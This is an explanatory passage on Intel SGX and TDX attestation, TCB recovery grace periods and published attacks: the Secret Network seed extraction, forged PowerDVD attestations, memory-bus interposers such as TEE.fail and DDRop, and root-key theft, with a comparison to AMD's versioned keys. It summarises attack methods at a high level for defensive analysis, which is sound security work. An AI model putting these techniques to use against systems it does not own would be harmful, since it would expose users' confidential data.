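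In other cases, the fix arrives before Intel has set up a way to check for it. On 11 August 2026, Intel released microcode for a flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX, but described the TCB recovery only as "planned" and gave no date (Intel, 2026). Owners could install the fix immediately, but their customers could not yet use Intel's lists to require it.

Even an operator that follows these disclosures closely may patch some servers later than others. On the same day, Flashbots, which runs blockchain systems on TDX servers, announced that it had fixed two other TDX vulnerabilities on all its affected systems before those vulnerabilities became public. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) adds that the servers for its BuilderNet network would get the patches "shortly". Flashbots considered these servers less urgent because no untrusted person had privileged access to them.

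## What happens while out-of-date machines are still accepted?

Van Schaik and colleagues found that manufacturers often take weeks or months to release the BIOS that contains a fix, so many owners cannot install it on the day the flaw becomes public. If relying parties demanded the fix at once, they would reject these owners' machines. Intel therefore publishes each fix first and, by default, enforces it later. During this grace period, a machine with a publicly known flaw can still pass attestation as up to date.

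The delay gives honest owners time to patch, but it gives the same time to an owner who wants to exploit the flaw.

### Why Intel delays enforcement

Intel's first attestation service, which used EPID, could follow only one schedule because every relying party got its answers from the same Intel server. Intel explained in August 2023 that some software vendors wanted a longer delay, some wanted a shorter one or none, and some wanted it to vary with the service they offered. Intel chose a length that satisfied most of them. Vendors often could not install the updates themselves because the machines belonged to their customers.

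Under DCAP, relying parties can set their own grace periods. A data centre can delay loading Intel's new list into its cache, but the old list usually expires after 30 days, and the delay applies to every program there. A relying party can also write its own rule into the software that verifies attestations, and the rule can differ between enclaves.

Cloud companies also need time to patch their whole fleets, and their customers may have to update their own software, according to *Platform TCB*, Intel's guide to its Trust Authority verification service. Statuses other than UpToDate are therefore common after a recovery. Intel accepts that customers may have to tolerate them "within well-defined limits" to keep their services running.

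Updates can also cause trouble. In 2022, Intel planned to enforce one set of fixes from 19 July, but functional problems appeared on some products, so it postponed enforcement, aiming for 18 April 2023 at the latest. Intel said the problems did not make the fixes less effective, but enforcement in July would have forced some owners to choose between a troublesome update and a loss of service. The lists can contain mistakes too. In 2025, the early list for recovery 19 had an error that an Intel forum moderator, Scott_R_Intel, described as "over-enforcing" in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. Relying parties on the default list avoided it.

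### From six weeks to twelve months

In August 2023, Intel's default was to release new certificates and lists about six to eight weeks after disclosure. The gap has since grown to a year. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix, reports a gap of up to six months for the March 2024 recovery and twelve months for the November 2024 recovery. Fortanix sells products in this area, but Intel's own documents confirm the year-long gap. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, announced a 12-month policy, and Intel's published dates match it exactly. The six-month figure rests on Beekman's account.

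A relying party chooses between the early and standard lists through a parameter in its request to Intel. If it leaves the parameter out, it gets the standard list.

Intel gives these dates for the three latest recoveries in its table:

| Recovery | Covers | Early list requires the fixes from | Standard list requires them from | Required by default in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | SGX and TDX | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | Yes |
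| 20 | SGX and TDX | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | Yes |
| 21 | TDX only | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | No |

Recoveries happen more than once a year, so the default list can fall several recoveries behind. From 10 February to 13 May 2026, the standard list for TDX required only the fixes up to recovery 18, although Intel had already published recoveries 19, 20 and 21. Intel now also lets relying parties request a list by its recovery number. In March 2026, for example, a data centre that had installed everything up to recovery 20 could request the list for that recovery, which was stricter than the default but did not require the new TDX module.

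In December 2026, a relying party on default settings requires recovery 20 but not recovery 21. This should make no difference for SGX, because recovery 21 covers only TDX. But a fourth-generation Xeon server with TDX module 1.5.16 and all the older fixes still passes as up to date, even though it lacks the fixes for the migration flaw and the others that Google found. Intel disclosed those flaws almost ten months ago in an advisory it rated high severity.

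The early list rates the same server OutOfDate, and so does Trust Authority, which applies each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it.

Even the early list does not yet cover the TDX module flaws that Intel disclosed on 11 August 2026, or the microcode flaw disclosed the same day, for which Intel has only planned a recovery. If Intel keeps to its 12-month policy, default verifiers will not require fixes for any of these flaws before August 2027.

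The longer gap also made knowing which list a relying party uses more important. The early and standard lists are valid at the same time, so a cloud company that supplies the hospital's list from its own cache could choose the standard one and delay a fix for a year. According to Beekman, a relying party that had only Intel's root certificate could not detect this. Each list carried a recovery number, but the relying party had no signed record of which numbers were current.

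Fortanix reported the problem to Intel in September 2024, and Intel began publishing a signed record of the numbers in April 2025. The hospital can now compare the number on its list with that record and reject a list that is too old. This protects the hospital only if its software makes the comparison.

### How a trusted machine exposed the Secret Network

Secret Network is a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. Anyone can read every transaction on most blockchains, but Secret Network's users encrypt theirs, and only the enclaves on the network's computers, or nodes, can decrypt them. The network's currency had a total market value of about $150 million in early October 2022.

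Every node's enclave held the same 32-byte secret, called the consensus seed. The enclaves used it to derive the keys to all private messages and to stored data such as account balances. The seed had never changed, so anyone who obtained it could read the network's entire history of private transactions.

A new machine received the seed in five steps:

1. Its enclave generated a key pair and obtained a signed attestation report from Intel's server.
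2. The machine published the report and its public key on the blockchain.
3. Existing nodes checked the report, the hash of the enclave, and whether the hardware was secure against known flaws.
4. They encrypted the seed with the new machine's public key and published the result.
5. The new enclave decrypted the seed and stored it in an encrypted file on the machine.

After that, the machine did not have to attest again when it restarted or received an update. A later TCB recovery could keep vulnerable machines from joining, but it could not take the seed away from a machine that already had it.

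The researchers who discovered ÆPIC Leak told Intel about it on 5 December 2021, and it became public on 9 August 2022. Code for the attack was publicly available. For machines that used EPID, Intel planned to enforce the fix by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after the public disclosure. Until then, its server would rate vulnerable machines as trusted.

Members of the Secret Network community believed the flaw did not affect them because the network's documentation required server hardware with a particular Intel management system, and the original ÆPIC Leak paper included no attacks on processors of that kind. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with a Rocket Lake Xeon processor and found that it was vulnerable. They also found that the network accepted machines that were not servers, despite its documentation.

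They registered their server by following the ordinary set-up instructions. A node that proposed new blocks needed a deposit of at least $35,100, but one that only kept a copy of the data just had to pass attestation. Once the enclave had stored the seed in a file, they interrupted it while it was opening that file, used ÆPIC Leak to recover the file's key, and decrypted the seed.

With the seed, they could have read every user's balances and transfers. To protect users' privacy, they decrypted only their own transactions, including one involving a digital collectible they had created with a hidden image. The seed did not let them steal funds or issue new tokens, although a thief could have taken assets that depended on hidden data, such as a collectible containing a login key.

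Accepting only up-to-date machines would not have kept this server out, because Intel's server rated it as trusted. Secret Network could not choose an earlier date either, because the EPID service had one schedule for everyone. Intel was still describing an optional early response as a new feature in August 2023.

### What the repair left exposed

Van Schaik and colleagues alerted Secret Network's developers on 1 October 2022. Three days later, the developers stopped all new registrations by revoking the key that gave the network access to Intel's attestation server. On 2 November, they began to admit processors that did not have the flaw. They identified these processors by the group number in each attestation. This number depends on the processor type and microcode version. Intel does not publish what the numbers mean, so the developers needed Intel's help to decide which groups to block.

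Intel also brought its recovery forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms. Popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023.

The freeze closed the network to vulnerable machines 56 days after the flaw became public, whereas Intel's original schedule would have let them join for 210 days. But SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' website, explains that an attacker only had to join before the freeze. Joining required a suitable PC but no special skill, and some vulnerable models were inexpensive. The attacker could then extract the seed from the stored file months later without contacting the network again.

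Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. Some of those nodes' operators may have joined without bad intentions but could have changed their minds later. The estimate also excludes any attackers who used a safe node to prepare a copy of the seed for a vulnerable machine, because they could do so without leaving a record on the blockchain. Nobody can tell from the available evidence whether anyone else obtained the seed.

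The network later switched to a new seed, and operators erased the old one. The switch protects new transactions, but the old encrypted ones remain on a public blockchain, where anyone with a copy of the old seed can decrypt them. Van Schaik and colleagues advise users to assume that all those transactions are compromised.

### Why PowerDVD accepted machines flagged out of date

Intel's warning system worked for PowerDVD, as it had not for Secret Network, but CyberLink chose to override it. PowerDVD downloads the keys for ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs from CyberLink's server, which first requests an attestation. The server sent the keys even when Intel reported GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE.

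Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation keys from a computer with a Skylake processor that lacked the 2018 fix for Foreshadow. They then ran CyberLink's key-download program outside SGX and used the stolen keys to sign a statement that it was running in a genuine enclave. CyberLink's server accepted the statement and sent the disc keys. The researchers added these to VLC, a free video player, and played an unmodified disc on a Linux machine without SGX.

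If CyberLink had accepted only fully patched machines, it would have rejected this attestation, because the stolen keys belonged to a group for the old microcode version.

CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept out-of-date machines. PowerDVD's customers want to watch films at home, and many would not know how to install a new BIOS. Intel has also dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation consumer processors, so the software depends on older machines, some of which can no longer reach trusted status. Rejecting out-of-date machines would have stopped paying customers from playing their discs. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting these machines, which would leave PowerDVD open to nearly every known SGX attack.

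### Security or availability

The risk of a grace period depends on how much a single vulnerable machine can expose. If the hospital keeps its own scans on one rented server, a flaw in that server exposes only those scans. On Secret Network, every node had the key to everyone's transactions. If 4 of the 100 nodes in such a network are vulnerable, a lenient rule risks every user's privacy to keep 4 nodes that a strict rule would exclude.

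The risk of a grace period also depends on who runs the machine. Flashbots had a reasonable case for patching its BuilderNet servers later than others, because no untrusted person had privileged access to them. The hospital cannot reason this way about a cloud company it doesn't trust. A grace period gives that company more time to use a published attack on its own server, and the company may also control when the fix is installed.

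Beekman objects that twelve months is far longer than normal practice for security patches. The BIOS survey partly supports him, since twelve months is about seven times the overall median of 52 days and nearly three times the slowest manufacturer's 125 days. Those figures measure how long a fix took to become available, and owners need more time to install it, but they support a delay of several months better than a full year.

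The strongest argument for some delay is that refusal can do immediate harm. If doctors are waiting for the results, the hospital may prefer to use a server with a hard-to-exploit flaw rather than have no server. It may have no other supplier with up-to-date machines. A relying party in that position should be able to accept the risk, and DCAP lets it do so.

This is a weaker argument for making the longest delay the default. A relying party that has never read Intel's guidance gets the standard list and may not know that it is accepting machines with published flaws. With a strict default, the relying party would notice the rejected machines at once and could decide whether to make an exception. Someone who steals a secret during the grace period may leave no sign, and the relying party cannot get the secret back.

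### Limiting the damage

A relying party protecting valuable secrets can request the early list, check the list's number against Intel's signed record, and refuse machines that fall short. As Secret Network found, it also needs a way to block hardware before Intel changes that hardware's status. The researchers suggest that the network could stop registrations automatically whenever someone publishes a new flaw. This would cause fairly little disruption, because existing nodes could keep running while new ones waited.

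A relying party that has to accept out-of-date machines can set limits. *Platform TCB* includes sample rules that require a minimum date for a machine's TCB level or that allow only certain missing fixes. Another sample rule accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after the date of its TCB level.

The seven-month rule gives operators uneven amounts of time because it counts from the date of the machine's level, not from the disclosure of the flaw. If each level has the date of its recovery, a machine at recovery 19 would pass until 13 December 2025, four months after recovery 20 appeared. A machine at recovery 20 would pass until 12 March 2026, only 30 days after recovery 21. If more than seven months separated two recoveries, operators would have no grace period. Counting from the disclosure of the missing fix would make the limit more predictable.

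Van Schaik and colleagues also recommend using several keys instead of one master key. They suggest that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups and give each group different disc keys. The latest version of the discs' copy protection has a tracing feature, so if a pirated film appeared, CyberLink could find the leaked key and have it revoked. Revocation would protect future discs but not those already on sale.

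Separate keys are harder to arrange on a blockchain, where every node has to process the same private data. The network could still use a different seed for each period, so that one theft would reveal a few months of transactions and not the whole history. It could also require an invitation to join, so that an attacker would need more than a vulnerable PC. Van Schaik and colleagues propose using single-use tokens as invitations.

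All of this is easier before a flaw appears. Secret Network's original protocol made the seed difficult to change, so its developers had to build a way to replace it while the old one was at risk. Van Schaik and colleagues advise every enclave developer to prepare a recovery plan that keeps affected machines away from sensitive data until they have the fix. The plan should also cover data on machines that passed attestation earlier, because their owners may attack the stored files later. Asking those owners to delete the files helps only if they are honest and have kept no copies.

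A relying party has to exclude or patch vulnerable machines before it replaces a secret. If Secret Network had issued a new seed while vulnerable machines could still join, an attacker could have obtained it in the same way as the old one.

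## Which compromises can a new version number not repair?

Intel could eventually keep vulnerable machines off Secret Network because it had a fix for ÆPIC Leak, and because the attack had not exposed the secrets from which chips derive their keys. A new version number restores trust in a chip only under four conditions:

- The chip's root provisioning key is still secret.
- An update can close the flaw.
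- Nobody has stolen the vendor's signing keys or its copies of the chips' root keys.
- The vendor still services the chip.

Intel describes TCB recovery as adding the latest signed components to the TCB. This assumes that a new component can fix the problem. Since 2024, researchers have reported attacks on Intel hardware that violate the first two conditions.

### A stolen root key

Foreshadow and the attacks that followed it apparently did not expose the root keys. The one-way chain starts from the root provisioning key, so a thief who has that key can compute the keys for every version. In the toy example with four microcode versions, the thief would have K4 at once, even if Intel released version 4 two years after the theft.

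A thief who has a chip's root provisioning key and knows how the derivation works can also compute its PCK without the chip, as Intel does from its own copy of the key. He can then sign attestations for any security version of that chip, and a relying party cannot distinguish them from the chip's own. If he also has the root sealing key and the owner value stored in the firmware, he can compute the sealing keys and open the enclaves' files. Updating the chip does not prevent either attack.

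On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel chip and that the root sealing key was also compromised. The chip was from Gemini Lake, a line of inexpensive processors that Intel sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron. According to heise online, he got past the protection on a debugging mode that Intel reserves for hardware developers under contract.

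Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was encrypted, so an attacker would have to break the encryption before using the key, and even then the key would apply only to that one machine. Intel added that the researchers had physical access to their test machines, which lacked the latest mitigations and a recommended write protection for the firmware. Some of the flaws the researchers used dated to 2017. Intel said the only affected processors with SGX were Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* treated the encryption as unbreakable and concluded that nobody needed to do anything.

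That conclusion became doubtful on 31 March 2026, when a Positive Technologies researcher posted that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) explains that this key decrypts the SGX key specific to each device. The word "global" implies that many chips share it. If so, anyone who has the wrapping key can decrypt the root key of another Gemini Lake chip, but only after getting into that chip and reading out the encrypted key.

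Intel did not dispute the claim. It said that the work appeared to extend the earlier research, that the researcher had again used unpatched and badly configured machines, and that TDX was unaffected.

An attack that extracts root keys is a threat even if it works only on unpatched machines. A key stolen with Foreshadow from an unpatched machine carries an old version number, so verifiers can reject it. But a root key has no version, so a thief can buy an unpatched computer, extract its root key and forge attestations that show every patch.

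Intel's stronger argument is that few models are affected. A hospital that rents Xeon servers can refuse every Gemini Lake processor without losing anything, since the PCK certificate contains a code for the processor family. An open network is more exposed, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable model that the network accepts, and in 2022 Secret Network was admitting ordinary PCs.

Intel responded by recommending that manufacturers finish configuring their machines and by changing its attestation service to refer to an updated advisory, INTEL-SA-00609. It called the changes to the service "informational" and made them for only one of the two affected processor models. A relying party might not notice them if its software reads only a machine's status and not the advisories behind it.

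Root keys on larger processors are not necessarily safer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the equivalent secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone.

### Memory encryption that microcode cannot change

A chip whose root keys remain secret can also have a flaw that no update can fix. A hardware unit called the memory encryption engine encrypts enclave data when it leaves the processor for main memory. SGX on older PCs also detected data that someone had altered or replaced with an earlier copy. Intel dropped those protections on servers to increase the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026).

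Encryption on the servers is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The encryption engine also cannot detect that an old value has replaced the latest one, because the old value still decrypts correctly.

Researchers exploited these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. They published four such attacks within about a year.

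| Attack | Public | Servers | Cost of equipment | Access | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Intel, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel and AMD, DDR4 memory | $50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | The ability to read and change SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | The PCK of a fully patched Intel server |
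| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD, DDR5 memory | $159 | One brief visit, then control of the server's software | Forged TDX attestations and a customer's memory |

Earlier work estimated the cost of watching a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and they consider it within reach of a hobbyist. The $159 figure for DDRop covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not assembly or research.

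SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke DCAP, Intel's certificate-based attestation. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a key stolen through the attack let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection. They described Battering RAM as a complement to WireTap, since WireTap mainly reads secrets and Battering RAM mainly tampers with memory.

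Battering RAM also shows that a software fix can fall short when the weakness is in the hardware. In 2024, the same team at KU Leuven published BadRAM, which broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device bypasses those fixes because the underlying hardware is still exposed.

Among Intel's servers, WireTap and Battering RAM affected only 3rd-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). After that, operators could no longer avoid the problem by buying newer Intel servers.

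Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot update the memory encryption engine in current processors through microcode. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Intel could raise the version number and give every chip a new PCK, but an owner with an interposer could steal the new key in the same way. Marking the affected processors as revoked would be accurate for a relying party that fears physical attack, but it would also shut down SGX and TDX on nearly all the Intel servers that support them, including those in locked data centres where no attacker can reach the memory. These machines therefore still pass as up to date, and a relying party cannot tell from that status who has physical access to them.

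### Forging an attestation without a key

WireTap and TEE.fail steal keys, which can then be used anywhere. With a PCK, Chuang and colleagues could certify attestation keys that they had made themselves, outside Intel's quoting enclave, and then sign any SGX or TDX attestation on any processor. The administrator in the hospital example would need the interposer only once and could then remove it and run his emulator on another computer.

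*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that forges an attestation without stealing a key. A device makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor goes on using the old contents. With it, an operator can start a virtual machine that contains a back door and replace the hash that records what the machine started with. TDX then produces an attestation in which the rogue machine appears to be the hospital's approved software. The processor, signature and PCK certificate are all genuine and only the hash is false, so the hospital would send its decryption key to the operator.

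A new PCK doesn't help here, because the chip would sign the next false statement with the new key too. But the forger has to use a machine with the interposer in it, so if he took no keys while he had access, this kind of forgery ends when somebody removes the interposer. A forger who has stolen a PCK can continue without it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues also used DDRop against someone else's virtual machine. They switched it into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings, after which its attestation looked normal. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The attack worked only under logical integrity, TDX's default memory protection. A stronger option, cryptographic integrity, blocks this attack but does not stop an operator from forging the attestation of their own virtual machine.

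DDRop is harder to notice than TEE.fail, which had to slow the memory down to suit old laboratory equipment. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

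An attacker may not need to compromise attestation. Chuang and colleagues returned to Secret Network, where every validating node's enclave holds the same master key. They used the interposer to read one node's private key out of its enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key. They did not attack Intel's quoting enclave or use a stolen PCK, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this.

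### A genuine GPU in another computer

TEE.fail also affected attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA Confidential Computing protects data while a GPU processes it, and the GPU produces its own attestation. A program that uses a protected GPU normally runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so the relying party checks attestations for both the GPU and the virtual machine.

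Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's half of the evidence with a stolen Intel key. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and it passed. This let them run GPU workloads with no protection while the user saw evidence of a protected GPU. They demonstrated the attack against an application that hosts Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a large language model, both built on dstack, Phala Network's tool for running software in TDX.

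The GPU's attestation was real, and the researchers did not have to extract a key from the GPU. But that attestation showed only that a genuine GPU existed somewhere. The relying party depended on the attested virtual machine to establish that this GPU was doing the work, and that machine's attestation was forged. New GPU keys would not repair this, since the stolen key belonged to the Intel processor.

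### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) points out that WireTap and Battering RAM assume an adversary with direct physical access to the hardware, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigation. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gave the same answer to a report of another physical attack on memory.

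This limit is defensible for a customer who trusts whoever guards the building. If the hospital rents from a large cloud company, SGX can protect it from a remote administrator, while locks and staff checks protect it from a technician with an interposer.

But customers often buy secure enclaves so that they do not have to trust the cloud provider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the technology as a way to keep a provider from seeing what its customers compute. De Meulemeester and colleagues list who might get the brief access that DDRop requires, including rogue technicians, anyone who handles the server in transit, and law enforcement agencies that can compel a company to give them access to its servers.

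The exclusion makes least sense for open networks. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain systems admit any machine with a trusted attestation, regardless of location, so an attacker can own the machine and keep it at home. They showed that a malicious operator of a BuilderNet server could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Flashbots later justified patching these servers after others by saying that only trusted people had privileged access to them. That justification relies on knowing the operators rather than on attestation.

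Since the disclosure, several such networks have begun to check where a machine is, or at least that it belongs to a known cloud company. Some are adopting a stricter rule and accepting only specific processors they know to be in secure places. DCAP makes this possible because each PCK certificate identifies the platform. Both measures again require trust in whoever checks the building, and attestation was supposed to reduce the need for such trust.

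### A stolen PCK that nobody has reported

If an attacker steals a chip's PCK but not its root key, Intel can revoke the PCK's certificate. Relying parties that download the updated revocation list will then reject anything signed with that PCK.

After the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists. It told relying parties to make sure their copies dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after it had announced the attack. Verifiers with an older list would still accept the fakes. Intel warned that the bot's attestations would also still pass in the verification tool included in the researchers' download, because the tool used a stored list.

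This case was unusually easy because the people who stole the key had published a paper and offered their forgeries to the public. Intel invites anyone who suspects malicious use of an attestation key to report it, but a careful thief could avoid suspicion by using the key only once, against the one relying party whose secret he wants.

If the hospital expects a particular server, it can reject attestations from every other platform. This does not help when the cloud company's technician has stolen the PCK from the server the hospital rents, because the forged attestations then carry the identity the hospital expects.

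Second-hand processors make the problem worse. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's SGX forum, Elod pointed out that someone could steal a processor's PCK months or years before its next owner installs it. Elod asked which recovery methods Intel supports, whether they require a full TCB recovery and how long they take. He also asked whether auditing the machine physically and then locking it away would be enough to rule out a stolen key. The thread had no replies as of 29 November 2025.

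An audit can find an interposer that is still in the machine, but it cannot show that nobody used one earlier, because reading the memory bus leaves no record in the processor. Locking the machine away prevents further key theft but does not reveal whether keys were already stolen.

A new version number could repair the compromise if the new owner first physically secures the machine and then installs microcode with a higher security version. The chip then derives a new PCK, which the previous owner cannot compute from the old one, and he no longer has the chip. The update does not close the flaw, but physical security keeps the attacker from using it again. The new owner's customers must also refuse the old version.

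The buyer needs an update that the chip has not had before. If the seller kept the chip fully patched, the buyer has to wait for Intel to issue a recovery that changes the processor's own version. Recovery 21 would not be enough, because it replaced only the TDX module, whose version is not part of the PCK certificate. A relying party reads that version from the attestation, where a thief with a PCK can write any number.

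Chuang and colleagues demonstrated TEE.fail on processors including the 5th-generation Xeon. The last recovery in Intel's table that changed that Xeon's processor version was number 20, in August 2025. A PCK stolen that October from a server with all the updates would therefore probably still pass as up to date in December 2026, even on Intel's early list, unless Intel had learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

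The other difficulty is that relying parties on the default list continue to accept the old version for a 12-month grace period after a suitable recovery. A buyer who wants to rule out impersonation sooner has to persuade his customers to use the early list or to set a rule for his machine.

Intel could shorten this by revoking a used processor's old certificate on request after the new owner updates the processor. The new certificate would remain valid. But the public notice about TEE.fail only provides a way to report suspected misuse, and a buyer who cannot rule out that the key was stolen has no specific misuse to report.

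### Intel's own keys

Every recovery also depends on secrets that Intel holds. Someone who copied Intel's store of root provisioning keys could compute the PCKs of a large number of chips, for all their security versions, and forge attestations for machines he had never touched. Ermolov's work may make the same forgery possible for a single chip.

Relying parties then could not reliably tell genuine attestations from false ones. Intel could revoke the certificates, but it could not issue trustworthy replacements based on the same root keys. Discarding the shared platform keys of multi-processor servers leaves fewer keys to steal, but the individual processors still hold their root provisioning keys.

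Files that enclaves have already stored would be safer, because their sealing keys also depend on the root sealing key. Intel says it generates that key at random, burns it into the processor's fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems. Its support staff have said the same on the company's forum. Costan and Devadas give a slightly different account, in which the chip generates the key internally. If Intel has traces to remove, the key was on its systems for a time, and customers have to trust that the deletion worked because outsiders cannot check it.

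A thief who stole Intel's certificate-signing key could certify PCKs that no chip has ever held. Intel could recover by revoking an intermediate certificate, or by getting every relying party to replace Intel's root certificate, which would be slow but would not require new chips.

Theft of the key that signs microcode would be more dangerous. The thief could write new microcode, give it the highest possible security version and load it on a machine they owned. If the chip works as Intel's 2015 tutorial describes, this microcode would then receive the first link of the one-way chain. A higher version number protects a chip only from microcode that carries a lower one. Intel could not easily stop the thief, because chips already in use would have to start rejecting the stolen key.

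None of the attacks described here reached Intel's key store or signing keys. But relying parties have no technical way to confirm that the store and keys are safe, so trusting any recovery requires them to trust Intel's internal security.

### After Intel stops servicing a chip

The fourth condition can fail without an attack. Intel warns that products past the end of servicing may no longer receive security updates, and one of the two processor models affected by the wrapping key is already in that position. Such a chip may have intact root keys and a flaw that new microcode could fix, as Skylake did when Downfall appeared in 2023. Only the vendor can sign the microcode, so the owner cannot carry out a recovery or pay another company to do it.

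Attestation also requires someone to keep issuing certificates and updating the lists after a chip is sold. When Intel closed its EPID service, chips that could use only EPID lost remote attestation, whether or not they had any flaw.

LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* reported in October 2026 that Xeon 7, code-named Diamond Rapids, will be the last processor to include SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* says Intel is dropping SGX in favour of TDX. LeMagIT sees this as an implicit admission that AMD's approach of protecting whole virtual machines was the better choice for cloud companies.

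Intel can continue TCB recoveries for processors already sold even after it drops SGX from new ones. It has a strong reason to do so for a while, because TDX on current servers relies on two SGX enclaves to sign its attestations. If Intel stopped maintaining those enclaves, it would undermine TDX, which it wants customers to adopt. Processors after Xeon 7 will need another way to sign TDX attestations.

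The risk to owners comes later, when the last SGX servers are old and fewer Intel customers need updates for them. A PCK certificate is valid for about seven years, but this doesn't commit Intel to providing microcode updates for that long. Operators who expect to keep a server after Intel stops servicing it need to plan for any serious flaw found after that date to be permanent.

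## Do AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators already work this way?

AMD's server processors work much as SGX does. A security fix gives the chip a new attestation key, and someone who stole only the old key cannot compute the new one. NVIDIA's GPUs also sign attestations, but NVIDIA deals with flawed firmware mainly by withdrawing its approval of that firmware. NVIDIA does not say in its attestation guides whether a fix changes the GPU's key.

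Four questions separate the designs:

- Does the key that signs attestations depend on the firmware version?
- Who certifies the new key after an update?
- How does a relying party recognise an old version?
- Can the maker revoke a single chip?

### AMD's versioned key

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts the memory of whole virtual machines, as TDX does. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the encryption keys and signs attestations. In early versions of SEV, it signed with one fixed key per chip. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) points out that AMD could not revoke that key, so a firmware update did not help once an attacker had extracted it. Researchers had already extracted such keys from first-generation EPYC server processors in 2019.

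The current version, SEV-SNP, replaced the fixed key with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the VCEK as a private signing key unique to each combination of chip and TCB version. On EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, the TCB version has room for eight SVNs, each from 0 to 255. AMD uses four of them, for the boot loader, a trusted execution environment, the SNP firmware and the processor's microcode.

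AMD did not publish how the chip derives the key, so Buhren and Krachenfels worked it out from the firmware:

1. The chip derives a 48-byte secret from its fuses.
2. It hashes this secret 255 − v times, where v is the boot loader's SVN. For version 3, that makes 252 hashes.
3. It puts eight zero bytes in front of the result and hashes once more. This closes the boot loader's part of the chain and starts the next component's.
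4. It does the same for the other seven numbers.
5. It hashes the result a final time and turns it into a signing key.

When the boot loader moves from version 3 to version 4, the chip hashes only 251 times in step 2 and gets a key that nobody can compute from the old one. This is the same one-way chain as in SGX, with a separate segment for each component.

Because of the order of the components, firmware that holds the secrets for boot loader 4 can step down to boot loader 3 and then derive keys for any version of the components that follow, including version 255. SGX does not allow this. Buhren and Krachenfels don't consider AMD's rule a vulnerability, because an insecure boot loader could leak those secrets anyway. But the hospital in the running example has to check all the version numbers, because if it checked only the microcode version, it might accept a key from a machine with a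 flawed boot loader.

### AMD's key server

To check an attestation from an AMD server, the hospital sends AMD's key server the chip's identifier and its version numbers. The key server creates a certificate for that combination on request and does not store it. AMD signs the certificate with a key for the product line, and the certificate is valid for seven years.

The host can also have the chip report a lower version than the one it runs, though never a higher one. This lets an operator keep attesting under an old certificate until it has the new one.

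AMD intends customers to fetch certificates before an update so that the upgrade goes smoothly. Its specification is inconsistent about whether they can request certificates for versions higher than any AMD has released. One passage allows it, but according to the list of error codes, the server rejects any version above the latest. As with Intel's certificates, fetching one early does no harm if the chip works as designed.

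The specification does not describe a signed list of statuses like Intel's TCB Info. The certificate contains the version numbers, and the hospital has to decide which are too low. There is no 12-month default for the hospital to overlook, but it will accept old versions indefinitely if it never sets a minimum.

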